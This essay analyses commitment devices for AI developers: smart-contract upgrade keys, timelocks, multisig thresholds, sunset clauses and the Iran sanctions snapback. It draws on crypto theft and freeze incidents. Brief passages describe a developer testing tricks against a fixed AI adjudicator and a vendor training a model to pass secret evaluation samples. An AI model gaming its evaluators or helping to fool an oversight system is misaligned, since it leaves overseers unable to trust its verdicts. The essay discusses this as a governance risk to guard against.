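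A promise to oneself has no second party. On the website stickK, users deposit money that they lose if they miss a goal, and they can name a referee to report whether they succeeded. In *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Oren Perez imagines a stricter version in which sensors check the result and the user cannot cancel. Someone who had promised to run every day would want to be released after breaking an ankle, but also on any cold morning. A referee can tell these cases apart more easily than a sensor can. Ulysses solved the problem by deciding beforehand when he would be untied and leaving the decision to sailors who could not hear the Sirens' song because they had wax in their ears.

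Governments face this problem over periods longer than a term of office. Perez points out that voters may refuse to pay for climate measures they expect later governments to abandon. Britain and New Zealand have responded with laws that create independent bodies to advise the government and monitor its progress. A later parliament could abolish these bodies, but doing so would hurt it politically. Physical structures can bind later governments more firmly. For example, the mayor of Providence, Rhode Island, promoted speed bumps, which are harder for a successor to undo than a lower speed limit.

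The comparison with Ulysses is weaker here, as Elster himself later stressed, because people who write constitutions often bind others more than themselves. The same would be true of a cap that outlasted the managers or governments that signed it. Perez wants stricter deliberation before anyone creates such a commitment, and a way to release people from it afterwards. He thinks this matters most for commitments in code, which courts, parliaments and civil disobedience have less power over.

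### The cost of inflexible contracts

Business partners often value the freedom to revise an agreement more than a guarantee that nobody will. Sklaroff (2017), in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, argues that smart contracts remove two useful kinds of flexibility. The first is in wording, because a program cannot use a standard such as "commercially reasonable efforts" from a sales agent. The second is in enforcement. Suppose a vendor ships poor goods and offers the customer 60 more days to pay to make up for it. They could agree to this in conversation under an ordinary contract, but a smart contract would require either new code, which they must pay for, or an option in the original program, which means planning for problems that may never arise.

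Sklaroff compares smart contracts with electronic data interchange, which companies adopted from the 1970s to exchange orders between their computers. Enthusiasts expected it to replace ordinary contracts. Four decades passed without a lawsuit over a contract formed this way, and some credited the system's precision. Sklaroff gives more credit to the managers who used it, because they knew one another and could easily adjust the system or make concessions. He also describes a 2017 lawsuit between the blockchain companies Ripple and R3 over an option that had become worth about $1 billion. Even these companies had used an ordinary contract. It obliged R3 to negotiate "in good faith", which a program cannot easily check.

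Sklaroff anticipates the reply that shared, open-source code would make detailed contracts cheap to write. He answers that the result is uncertain because users have to adopt each new standard voluntarily. Others might rely on the dispute services that some blockchains offer, but he objects that these services act as courts without the stable rules of interpretation that make courts predictable.

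A more modest reply is to use both kinds of contract. The legal scholar Gregory Klass notes that two businesses can sign a legal contract about how they will use a smart contract. Vague terms and exceptions could stay in the legal document while the program handled routine payments. The history Sklaroff recounts supports this, because companies frequently signed such agreements before exchanging data. He also limits his argument mainly to public blockchains, which anyone can join. On a private blockchain, a trusted operator can reverse a transaction.

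AI systems weaken the objection about wording, since a language model can apply a phrase like "reasonable efforts", though not always correctly. They help less with enforcement, because a model that rightly found the customer's payment late would still trigger the penalty unless the vendor could waive it. Letting the vendor waive the penalty is harmless because only the vendor bears the cost. The same power would be dangerous in the cap if the stake went to an outsider, because B could then sell its waiver.

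Holden and Malani see the difficulty of revising a smart contract as its main attraction, because it prevents hold-ups. They are concerned with parties who could exploit each other's investments, while Sklaroff has in mind partners who trust each other and want to go on trading. Rival AI developers are closer to the parties Holden and Malani describe. But their technology changes so quickly that fixed terms would soon be out of date, and Sklaroff expects inflexibility to do the most harm in that situation. An agreement can meet both concerns if neither developer can withdraw on its own and both can easily change the terms together. Many smart contracts now allow such changes through an upgrade key, a credential whose holders can replace the code.

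### When commitment becomes too easy

A tool that makes promises binding can make ultimatums binding too. Schelling imagined a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer final. Whoever speaks first wins, because the other side can only accept or get nothing. If the two negotiate by letter, each may sign a final offer before receiving the other's, and they may then lose a sale that both wanted.

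Hammond and colleagues warn that AI agents could enter a "commitment race", in which actors bind themselves to incompatible positions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a possible "arms race" in commitments between different companies' assistants. It compares making a coercive commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of a car so that the oncoming driver has to swerve.

The cap on training runs is worth 24 to A and B together, because each gets 20 with it and 8 without it. Suppose ordinary bargaining would give each a gain of 12, but each can instead program its negotiating agent to demand 20 of the 24 and never yield:

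| | B stays flexible | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A gains 12, B gains 12 | A gains 4, B gains 20 |
| **A commits** | A gains 20, B gains 4 | Neither gains anything |

If each committed two-thirds of the time, neither could do better by changing its own behavior. Both would then commit in 44 percent of negotiations and lose the agreement, and the average gain would fall from 12 to about 6.7. Fast agents make it more likely that both will commit, because each has little time to learn what the other has done. Schelling adds that a negotiator known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, so an agent might even benefit from refusing to read them.

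Conditional commitments could prevent some of these failures. If the agents could read each other's code, each could commit to an equal split with any agent that had made the same commitment. Hammond and colleagues think this kind of transparency is promising but note that it has no practical applications yet.

Stronger commitments also make threats more effective. According to Hammond and colleagues, victims of ransomware, which locks their data until they pay, would have more reason to pay if the hacker could prove that payment would restore the data. Governments could likewise back complicated demands with threats from AI-controlled weapons. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä finds one reason for optimism, which is that verifying a complicated commitment usually takes work from both sides, and the target of a threat has no reason to help. Simple automatic devices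 are the exception, because the target can understand them without much effort. They suit threats of destruction but can rarely express the terms of a detailed agreement.

The Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was such a device, meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had killed or disabled the country's leaders. A person with the power to stop the launch could prevent a mistaken one, but might also refuse to retaliate after a real attack, when retaliation could no longer save anyone. In the review condition, both w and d would be high. Removing the person makes the threat more credible but leaves nobody to catch a false alarm. Leskelä notes that the Soviet Union told outsiders little about the system, which weakened its value as a deterrent.

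Keeping a person involved is not always enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. According to Hammond and colleagues, the operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it.

A forfeited stake is less dangerous than a threat of this kind because the party that loses it agreed to the risk beforehand. The operator of a shared enforcement system could refuse to carry out any penalty against someone who had not accepted it. Leskelä similarly suggests adding basic rules of non-aggression to systems that verify commitments, to prevent their use for extortion. Requiring consent would exclude ransomware and automatic retaliation, but not a penalty that a weaker party had accepted only under threat from a stronger one.

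## Upgrade keys, delays and emergency stops

If A and B agree to raise the limit on training runs, the program that holds their stakes will go on enforcing the old limit until somebody changes its code. On Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, nobody can edit a program after publishing it. Programmers get around this by splitting an agreement into two programs. One, the proxy, keeps the money and records at a permanent address. The other contains the rules. Whenever someone uses the agreement, the proxy looks up the stored address of the rules and runs the code there. Anyone who can replace that address can replace the rules, even for money that people have already deposited.

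The credential for replacing that address is an upgrade key. In a careful design, several keyholders have to sign each change, a timelock delays it, and a smaller group can halt the agreement with an emergency pause. Suppose the cap has five keyholders, three of whom must sign, and a timelock of 14 days. Raising the limit from 100 units to 120 would then go as follows:

1. An engineer publishes a new rules program with a limit of 120. It has no effect yet, because the proxy still points to the old one.
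2. A and B compare the new code with the old. Besides the new limit, it might contain a line that sends both stakes to a stranger.
3. Three keyholders sign an instruction to point the proxy to the new program.
4. The timelock holds the instruction for 14 days. The old limit still applies, and the keyholders can cancel the change if A or B finds a problem.
5. After 14 days, anyone can trigger the instruction. The proxy switches to the new rules in one step, with the stakes still in place.

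In an investment program, a timelock protects users mainly by giving them time to withdraw their money before a change they dislike takes effect. A similar right to withdraw would defeat the cap, because A could use any pending amendment to take back its stake of 20 and start an oversized run. The delay should therefore give A and B time to veto a change without letting them withdraw. If a change could pass without A's consent, A would need some way to leave the agreement, but it should recover its stake only after auditors had cleared its earlier runs.

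Delay is dangerous when the change repairs a flaw, because publishing the repair shows thieves where the flaw is and gives them 14 days to exploit it. An emergency pause prevents this, but its designers have to decide what it stops. If a pause blocked only penalties, A could break the cap during the pause and still collect its stake at the end of the year, so the pause should freeze both stakes. If chips enforce the cap directly, a pause could either stop every large run or permit every large run, and rivals may disagree about which is safer.

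### How many keyholders should sign

Requiring more signatures makes it harder for thieves to change the rules, but also harder for honest keyholders to repair them. Suppose each of the five keyholders has a 5 percent chance of losing their key to a thief and a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when needed, and that all these events are independent. If three signatures are enough, thieves need at least three keys. The probability that they get them is

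10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

Honest keyholders cannot act if at least three of them are unavailable, and the same formula with 0.10 in place of 0.05 gives that probability. Other thresholds work in the same way:

| Signatures required | Thieves can act | Honest action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

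The best threshold depends on how much damage each kind of failure would do. If thieves would take both stakes, worth 40 together, requiring four signatures instead of three reduces the expected loss from theft by about 0.045 but raises the chance that a repair is blocked by 7.3 percentage points. Three signatures are therefore better if the loss from a blocked repair would be more than about 0.6. Misusing a pause does less damage than misusing an amendment, so two signatures might be enough to trigger a pause.

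The threshold also determines whether one side can outvote the other. Suppose A and B each appoint two keyholders and choose the fifth together. If a change requires three signatures, A's appointees and the fifth keyholder could loosen the cap without B's appointees. Requiring four means every change needs at least one signature from each side, but it also lets either side block a repair.

All these figures assume independence, which is doubtful. Keyholders often use the same kind of device, trust the same engineers and read the same messages. If there were even a 1 percent chance that one attack captured every key, the probability of theft would be about 1.1 percent with three signatures and 1.0 percent with four. Requiring a fourth signature would add almost no protection but would still make repairs much harder.

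In April 2026, thieves deceived a group of keyholders at Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* explains that they posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to build trust. Without stealing any keys, they obtained advance signatures from Drift's security council that effectively let them approve whatever they wanted. Drift had set its timelock to zero, and the thieves took about $285 million in twelve minutes.

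Attackers can also bypass the signers. Thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. The company's co-chief executive said they had manipulated the approval system so that transfers avoided the normal controls, according to The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026). Requiring more signatures offers no protection if the attacker can skip the human approval step.

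### Overrides that were missing or captured

In 2017, many companies kept ETH, Ethereum's currency, in digital wallets made by Parity Technologies. Hundreds of these wallets relied on one shared program for their rules, and its address was fixed in their code. Parity had left the shared program without an owner. On November 6, a user claimed ownership of it and then deleted it. This froze about 514,000 ETH, then worth roughly $150 million, in 587 wallets. The owners still had their keys, but the wallets had lost the code that responded to them. The owners could have fixed this easily if they had been able to point their wallets to a new program. In 2018, ETH holders voted down a proposal to restore the deleted program by changing Ethereum itself, and the money stayed frozen.

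Beanstalk, a project on Ethereum that issued its own dollar-linked currency, had an emergency override, which a thief used to steal its assets on April 17, 2022. Holders of Beanstalk's voting tokens could pass an emergency change by a two-thirds majority once the proposal was a day old. The thief submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets to themselves, waited a day, and borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. The thief used the loans to get enough votes to pass the proposal. The project lost about $182 million, of which the thief kept about $77 million after repaying the loans.

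Beanstalk's delay gave people a day to read the proposal, but the vote took effect at once, so nobody could react to the result. A timelock after the vote would have helped, as would counting only tokens held since before the proposal.

Rules that keep people from voting with borrowed tokens may leave the decision to a few large holders. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examined the 48 decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) with the largest treasuries. In a DAO, token holders vote on changes to shared code. The paper found that requirements to register or lock up tokens before voting, together with the delegation of votes, concentrated voting power. A and B can avoid token votes by naming their keyholders, but they would still need to know who employs those people and who might buy the employer.

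### Overrides that users did not expect

An agreement can be changed even if its code contains no upgrade key. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Travers Smith puts the loss at about 3.6 million ETH, then worth $50–60 million, or a third of the fund's capital. The fund's rules didn't allow anyone to take the money back. But on July 20, most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted new software that moved the ETH to a program from which investors could withdraw it. A minority rejected the change and continued the old record as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic.

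In this case, the community that ran the blockchain held the override. Lehmann uses the episode to argue that states putting a treaty on a blockchain would also have to trust the people who maintain it. If those people disliked a penalty, they could undo it without either state's consent. Such a reversal would be hard to organize, but The DAO's investors got their money back in under five weeks.

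On Sui, a newer blockchain, a similar intervention took about a week. In May 2025, thieves exploited a flaw in a software library to take more than $220 million from the exchange Cetus (*USCSA*, 2025). They moved about $60 million to Ethereum. The validators, who run the computers that process Sui's transactions, froze the remaining $162 million or so by ignoring all transactions from the thieves' addresses. In a vote weighted by stake, 90.9 percent supported a software change that let Sui move the money without the thieves' keys. Unlike Ethereum in 2016, Sui did not split in two. Most victims presumably welcomed the recovery, but it showed that a fairly small group of operators could stop any account from making payments.

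### The Arbitrum freeze

The most instructive case of 2026 combines several of these problems. On April 18, thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service for investing ETH, and moved some of it to Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum has a security council of twelve members, nine of whom must sign an emergency action. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes what the council did on April 21:

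1. It replaced the code through which messages from Ethereum enter Arbitrum.
2. The new code let it send a transaction as if the thief had sent it.
3. It used this to move 30,766 ETH, worth about $71 million, to an address that only a further decision by Arbitrum's token holders could unlock.
4. It restored the original code.

All of this took place in one indivisible transaction, so anyone who read the code the day before or the day after would have found the same program. Travers Smith believes the power was part of Arbitrum's design but that users may not have known about it. For the cap, A and B would need a permanent record of every upgrade, because inspecting the current code would not reveal a momentary change that had moved a stake.

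Several people who replied to Arbitrum's statement supported the freeze but objected that no published criteria governed future freezes. The council had used a general power to install code, which was not limited to stolen funds. It used the power again in October to freeze 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens after the Binance theft, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. A safer arrangement would let an emergency group freeze assets but not install new code.

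The nine signatures were also less independent than they look. If each keyholder had the same 5 percent risk, independent of the others, thieves would collect nine of twelve keys less than once in two billion attempts. But the council members all verified a transaction that Arbitrum's contributors had prepared, so an error or hidden instruction that escaped the first few members might well have escaped the others.

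Freezing the money was much quicker than releasing it. By May 8, token holders had voted to give the ETH to a fund for the theft's victims, with 90.96 percent in favor (The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*, 2026). But a US court had restricted the transfer on May 1, because people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea, the country blamed for the theft, also claimed the money. The court then allowed a vote to move the ETH to the lending service Aave while the case continued (The Defiant's *Court greenlights Arbitrum DAO vote*). An owner whose money the council froze by mistake could face a similar wait.

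The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* summarizes the opponents' main worry, that a council able to freeze a thief's money could be compelled to freeze anyone's. Courts have already issued orders of this kind. Travers Smith describes a 2023 case in which the English High Court ordered the company behind a financial application to use a known flaw in its code to recover assets from a $320 million theft. The cap's keyholders would face the same pressure. If A's government could give orders to three of the five, it could rewrite the agreement or block every amendment.

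### How common these powers are

Large systems often keep such powers. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) checked the logs of the 500 Ethereum contracts with the largest ETH balances for traces of an administrator's key. The contracts with such traces held about 2.5 million ETH. Contracts under administrators' keys also controlled about $200 billion in stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency) and other tokenized assets. These totals may include contracts whose administrators have only minor powers or have given up their powers, because a change of owner counted as a trace.

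Users can easily overlook an upgrade key. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) identified 83,085 contracts whose rules somebody had changed, and only 30 percent followed the usual standards for proxies. Anyone who checked only for a standard proxy would have wrongly concluded that the other 70 percent were fixed. A contract's history may not reveal the key either, because the key may never have been used. Of 1,660 proxies in earlier collections, 91.7 percent had never been upgraded, but their keyholders could have upgraded them at any time.

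The currency of a stake may also have an override. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, can freeze its tokens at any address. According to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*, the company claims to have frozen more than $7 billion worth in total, including over $1.5 billion within 30 minutes of the Binance theft. IBTimes UK reports that the thieves still had about $2.4 billion in Bitcoin and ETH, which have no issuer to freeze them. If A and B deposited their stakes in USDT, Tether could stop the program from paying a penalty even if the program had no upgrade key. Using Bitcoin or ETH would avoid this, but their prices fluctuate much more.

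### A legal duty to include a stop

Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. Anyone who sells or professionally deploys such a contract must make sure that it can be safely terminated or interrupted, in particular to prevent further accidental transactions. The contract must also have strict access controls, resist manipulation, and match the terms of the agreement it carries out. If somebody shuts it down, it must be possible to keep its code and transaction records.

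Article 36 requires a switch only in some smart contracts. A program that only held the stakes for the training cap would probably not be covered, while one that automatically sent A's computing logs to B's auditors might be. The article also doesn't specify who should control the switch. A switch that only A could use might satisfy the wording and still wreck the agreement.

The European Commission has proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that simplifies EU digital law, according to the legislation tracker BILL. But the Omnibus consists of separate acts, and the one that became law in July 2026 concerns AI. On the act on data, the member states agreed only a negotiating position on October 21. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that talks with the European Parliament would begin once Parliament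 had agreed its own position. On November 10, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the member states' text as a negotiating position, so the duty in Article 36 was still in force then.

### When a new model amends the agreement

Someone can change what an agreement allows by updating its AI adjudicator, without altering the text or the program that holds the stakes. Suppose the agreement caps A at 100 units per run, and last year's model counted two stages of 60 units as one run. If an updated model counts them as two runs, A may now use 120 units across the two stages, and B has lost as much protection as if the keyholders had raised the cap.

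The company that trains the model therefore effectively holds an upgrade key, as does anyone who can edit the model's instructions, change its settings or choose which documents it consults. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, one employee might be able to make such a change without a delay or a second signature. A and B could reduce this risk by running their own copy and recording a hash, a short code computed from the model's files and instructions. A different hash proves that the files or instructions have changed, but not whether the change affects any verdict.

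An update to the model should count as an amendment only if it changes decisions. If every update counted, B could demand a concession before agreeing to a routine security fix, and if none did, the vendor could rewrite the cap through an update. To test an update, A and B could assemble 500 sample disputes, have a human panel decide them, and run both the old and the new model on all of them. An update that changed no verdict could take effect after a short notice, but one that changed the outcome of a disputed question would need the same signatures and delay as a new clause.

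A and B have to compare the two models' verdicts case by case. Suppose each model agrees with the panel in 490 of the 500 disputes, but all ten of the old model's mistakes favor A and all ten of the new model's favor B. Both models are 98 percent accurate, yet the update has changed 20 verdicts, all to B's advantage. If no verdict changed in 500 randomly chosen disputes, A and B could be 95 percent confident that the update would change fewer than about 0.6 percent of verdicts in disputes of the same kind. They would learn little from this about disputes over a new training method. The samples should also stay secret from the vendor, which could otherwise train the new model to pass.

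Arbel and Hoffman suggest accepting later versions by default. This is convenient for small improvements, but A and B should not rely on it if the vendor competes with either of them or might be pressured by one of their governments.

Refusing all updates would also be unsafe, because A could keep testing tricks against a fixed model until one worked. If B discovered the trick, the cap would still be unprotected during the two-week wait for a new model. The emergency group could suspend the model at once, hold both stakes and send pending cases to a human panel. The group should not be able to install a replacement, because choosing the new model might also mean choosing who wins those cases. Once A and B had agreed on a replacement, it would go through the ordinary signatures and delay.

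They would also have to decide which version judges a run that began before the change. Normally it should be the version in force when the run began, because A planned the run with that version's rulings in mind. If the run relied on a trick against the old model, the panel should judge it instead.

The keyholders may use AI to check a proposed update. If all five rely on the same model, one mistake could produce five approvals. They should use different models and have at least some people examine the changed verdicts directly. The old adjudicator should not be the only check on its successor, because it may have the same blind spots.

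The vendor may eventually stop supporting the old model, and A and B may not agree on a replacement. If the vendor's latest model then took over automatically, the developer that expected to benefit from it could reject every alternative. A human panel is a better default, provided neither side can predict whom it will favor.

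## Expiry dates, renewal and withdrawal

A sunset clause ends the agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it. Keyholders must sign before anyone can change the cap on training runs, but the agreement can expire without their signatures. Developers A and B could instead leave the cap open-ended and let either of them withdraw after giving notice. They could also review the cap every year without putting the agreement up for renewal.

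### Who gains from the default

The default is what happens if A and B cannot agree when the term ends. Suppose A has pulled ahead by then. Without a cap, A would get 14 a year and B only 4, while a renewed cap would still give each 20. If the cap lapses unless both renew it, A can demand a transfer from B in return for its consent. Renewal raises their joint total from 18 to 40, and if they split the gain of 22 equally, A ends up with 25 and B with 15. B in effect gives A 5 a year for a cap that previously required no transfer. If the cap instead continues until both agree to end it, A cannot threaten to let it lapse, and each keeps 20.

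Continuation can be just as one-sided. Suppose that neither is ahead, but a new training method has made the old limit suit B. The old limit now gives A 10 and B 22, an updated one would give each 20, and having no cap would give each 8. The table shows the results if the developers can pay each other and always split the gain over the default equally:

| What has changed | The cap lapses unless both renew | The cap continues unless both end it |
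|---|---|---|
| A has pulled ahead | A gets 25, B gets 15 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |
| The old limit now suits B | A gets 20, B gets 20 | A gets 14, B gets 26 |

Letting the agreement lapse favors the party that can best do without one, while continuing it favors the party that likes the old terms. A and B should choose between these defaults when they sign, as they should with the adjudicator.

"Automatic renewal" often means only that the agreement continues unless one party objects. A could still object and demand its 5. Such a clause keeps the cap in place if both sides forget the expiry date, but it hardly affects the bargaining.

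### The end-date problem

A known end date can undermine an agreement long before it arrives. Suppose the cap lasts five years and only the prospect of future dealings supports it. In year five, neither developer has a later year in which to punish the other, so both break the cap. Both can foresee this in year four. Keeping the cap that year wouldn't change what happens in year five, so they break it then too. The same reasoning applies to years three, two and one, so the cap never takes hold, however patient the developers are.

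This argument requires A and B to be certain of the end date and of each other's reasoning. With one-year terms that they may renew, no year is definitely the last. Let r be the chance of renewal after a year in which both kept the cap, and let the discount factor δ now reflect only impatience. If a breach ends cooperation for good, A keeps the cap as long as

rδ ≥ ½.

With δ at 0.9, r must be at least about 0.56. If A came to believe that B would probably not renew, the cap could collapse well before it expired.

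A stake avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on future dealings. In the running example, breaking the cap in any year, including the fifth, raises A's expected loss by 14 and gains it at most 12. A therefore has no reason to break the cap in year five. The reasoning that undid the earlier years started from a breach in year five, so it no longer applies. But the program must keep the stakes until the auditors have finished their last check. If it returned them on the final day, A could begin an oversized run in the final month and get its stake back before anyone noticed. Holding the stakes for another six months would cost each developer about 0.5 in lost interest. The auditors and the adjudicator would also have to stay in office for those months.

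Treaty law has a similar rule. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention (FCDO, 1980), the end of a treaty frees the parties from performing it further but leaves intact the rights and obligations it has already created. A state that broke a treaty in the treaty's last month would still be responsible for the breach.

Neither the stake nor Article 70 covers preparation for the cap's expiry. A could spend year five buying chips and start an enormous training run the day after the cap expired. B would expect this and do the same, so the race could resume while both were still obeying the cap.

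### Notice and changed circumstances

A right to withdraw need not ruin the cap if it requires enough notice. An unexpected breach benefits A because it gets 32 while B is still holding back. If A must give a year's notice, B can prepare, and both will drop the cap on the same day and get 8. As long as the cap is worth 20 to A, A does better by staying. The notice period must be at least as long as B needs to catch up, and the cap and both stakes must remain in force throughout.

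Under the Vienna Convention, a state may not leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. A material breach by one side of a two-party treaty also entitles the other to end or suspend it.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the rule as applying only in exceptional circumstances.

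If the cap were a treaty, Article 62 would rarely help. Suppose training became so efficient that a limit of 100 units no longer restrained anyone. The cap would be useless, but A would have to do no more than before, so its obligations would hardly have been transformed. A would have a better case if every useful model now needed continual training and the cap kept A from serving its customers. It would still have to argue that nobody foresaw the change, which is difficult with a technology known for changing quickly. A and B would do better to write their own condition, such as a right to renegotiate once the computing power needed for a given capability has fallen by 90 percent.

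The procedure is also slow. A would have to notify B of its reasons and, unless the matter was especially urgent, wait at least three months for an objection. If B objected, the two would have twelve months to find a solution. Either could then go to a conciliation commission, whose conclusions are not binding. A program that didn't account for this procedure might take A's stake in the first week. The code therefore needs to be able to record that a withdrawal is disputed and hold both stakes until somebody resolves the dispute. The cap should apply in the meantime, because otherwise A could escape it just by filing a claim.

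### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The UN sanctions on Iran show how an automatic penalty with an expiry date works between states. In July 2015, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed a deal limiting Iran's nuclear program and provided for lifting sanctions. The resolution would expire after ten years, and the Iranian nuclear issue would then leave the Council's agenda (UN, 2015). The resolution also contained a process, soon known as the snapback, for restoring the sanctions if Iran did not comply.

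Any participant in the deal could start the process by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. New sanctions normally need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members, so Russia or China could have blocked them. Under the snapback, continuing the relief required those votes instead. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains that a permanent member still in the deal could bring the sanctions back by proposing continued relief and then vetoing its own proposal.

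The planned end date, October 18, 2025, put pressure on both sides. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) would lose the snapback that day, and because the process took 30 days, they had to start it by September 18. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 26, 2025* (2025), they had offered in July to extend the deadline if Iran met conditions including full cooperation with nuclear inspectors. The E3 (2025) gave notice on August 28.

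On September 19, a resolution to continue the relief received only four votes (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025), so it failed without a veto. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, until April 18, 2026, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). Iran reportedly offered inspectors immediate access to its Natanz facility in return. Its president said that the United States had wanted all of Iran's enriched uranium in exchange for a three-month delay (JINSA, *Iran Summary — September 2025*, 2025). The Council rejected the extension on September 26, again with four votes in favor, and the sanctions returned the next day. By September 28, the UN had reissued its list of sanctioned people and companies and the European Union had put its own rules into force, according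 to Iran Watch (2025).

Russia and China deny that any of this was valid. They argue that the three European countries had no right to use the snapback because they had broken the deal themselves, and that the United States had no right to use it either because it left the deal in 2018. They say Resolution 2231 expired in full on October 18, which ended the sanctions. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) gives the opposing view, that the snapback was valid and only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have expired. Each side therefore relies on an automatic clause, and they disagree about which clause took effect.

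An earlier attempt had failed at the same point. In September 2020, the United States declared that it had restored the sanctions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), the UN Secretary-General replied that it was uncertain whether the United States had started the process and that he could not proceed. UN officials carried out the same clause in 2025 but not in 2020, so it still depended on someone deciding whether a valid notice had triggered it.

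AI agents that obey treaties would run into this problem too. The proposal in *Treaty-Following AI* relies on a stable, certified text. After October 18, 2025, governments disagreed about which resolutions were in force. Without a ruling that all of them accepted, such agents, had they been in use, might have followed different resolutions depending on which government they served.

Enforcement since then has been patchy. The committee that oversees the sanctions has no chair and cannot work. Russia and China rejected eight candidates for its panel of expert monitors in April 2026, and on September 17 they vetoed the panel's renewal (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026)). Britain says the sanctions still bind every UN member. In October 2026 Iran was letting inspectors work only at the Bushehr power plant, and they could not verify its 440 kilograms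 of highly enriched uranium, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). It is hard to tell what the sanctions contributed to this, because the inspectors had left during the attacks of June 2025, before the snapback, and a second war began in February 2026.

The snapback also worked only once, so although the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, any new sanctions would need a vote that Russia and China can veto. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reports that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic for this reason.

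For the cap, a program that already holds the stakes can at least carry out the penalty without needing every government to cooperate. But A and B should agree on who decides whether an accusation is valid. They should also agree that an accusation made before the end date can still be decided after it. Otherwise, the accused has a strong reason to stall, and the accuser has a reason to make the accusation early, on weak evidence.

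### Routine renewals and sudden refusals

The Iran sanctions have no end date, but the panel that monitored them needed renewing every year. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that the oversight committee, unlike the panel, has no fixed term. Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning because that would have taken a majority, but a veto was enough to end the panel. The panel lost its mandate while the sanctions remained in force on paper.

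Renewals can go smoothly for years before one is blocked. UN experts monitored the sanctions on North Korea for 14 years under a mandate that the Security Council renewed annually, until Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024. In September 2025, the Council unanimously extended its sanctions on Sudan for another year, according to Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), but a unanimous vote may take place with or without a careful review.

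National legislatures sometimes use an expiry date to make a measure easier to accept, then remove the date. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an end date of December 31, 2005, and in 2006 made 14 of them permanent. These examples are too few to show how often renewal is a formality, but they suggest that an expiry date protects people only if somebody is prepared to refuse renewal, and that the party that refuses may have something to hide.

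### What a real choice requires

People can refuse to renew an AI system only if they have something to replace it with. Suppose an AI adjudicator makes the cap worth 17 a year to each developer, after allowing for its mistakes. A human panel would make it worth 18 but would take six months to assemble, and nobody would enforce the cap during those months. Without enforcement, each developer gets 8 a year, so switching would give each of them half of 8 plus half of 18, or 13, in the first year. If A and B looked only one year ahead, they would renew the worse system every time. The company that runs the AI system could also raise its annual fee by almost 4 for each developer without losing their business.

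If A and B each paid 0.5 a year to keep a panel ready, they could switch without the gap, and the company would have to improve its system or lower its price. The panel should decide some real disputes every year, partly because people lose skills they don't use. Comparing its decisions with the AI system's would also give A and B better evidence for deciding whether to renew than the company's report. To use the panel at short notice, they would need their own copies of the case records and logs, in a form another adjudicator could read.

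The parties also have to decide about renewal early enough to prepare a replacement. UN Security Council *Resolution 2224 (2015)*, which extended the mandate of an earlier panel on Iran, scheduled the next review for one month before the mandate ran out. A month may be enough to extend a mandate, but not to replace an AI system if the replacement takes six months to prepare.

The cap and the AI system's mandate can have different defaults. A and B could let the cap continue until both agree to end it, and let the mandate lapse every two years unless both renew it. A lapse would send new disputes to the human panel, so the rules would still have someone to apply them, which the Iran sanctions rules did not. Either developer could still refuse renewal as a bargaining tactic, but would gain little if the panel was neutral and ready to work.

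## Whether enforced terms could become permanent

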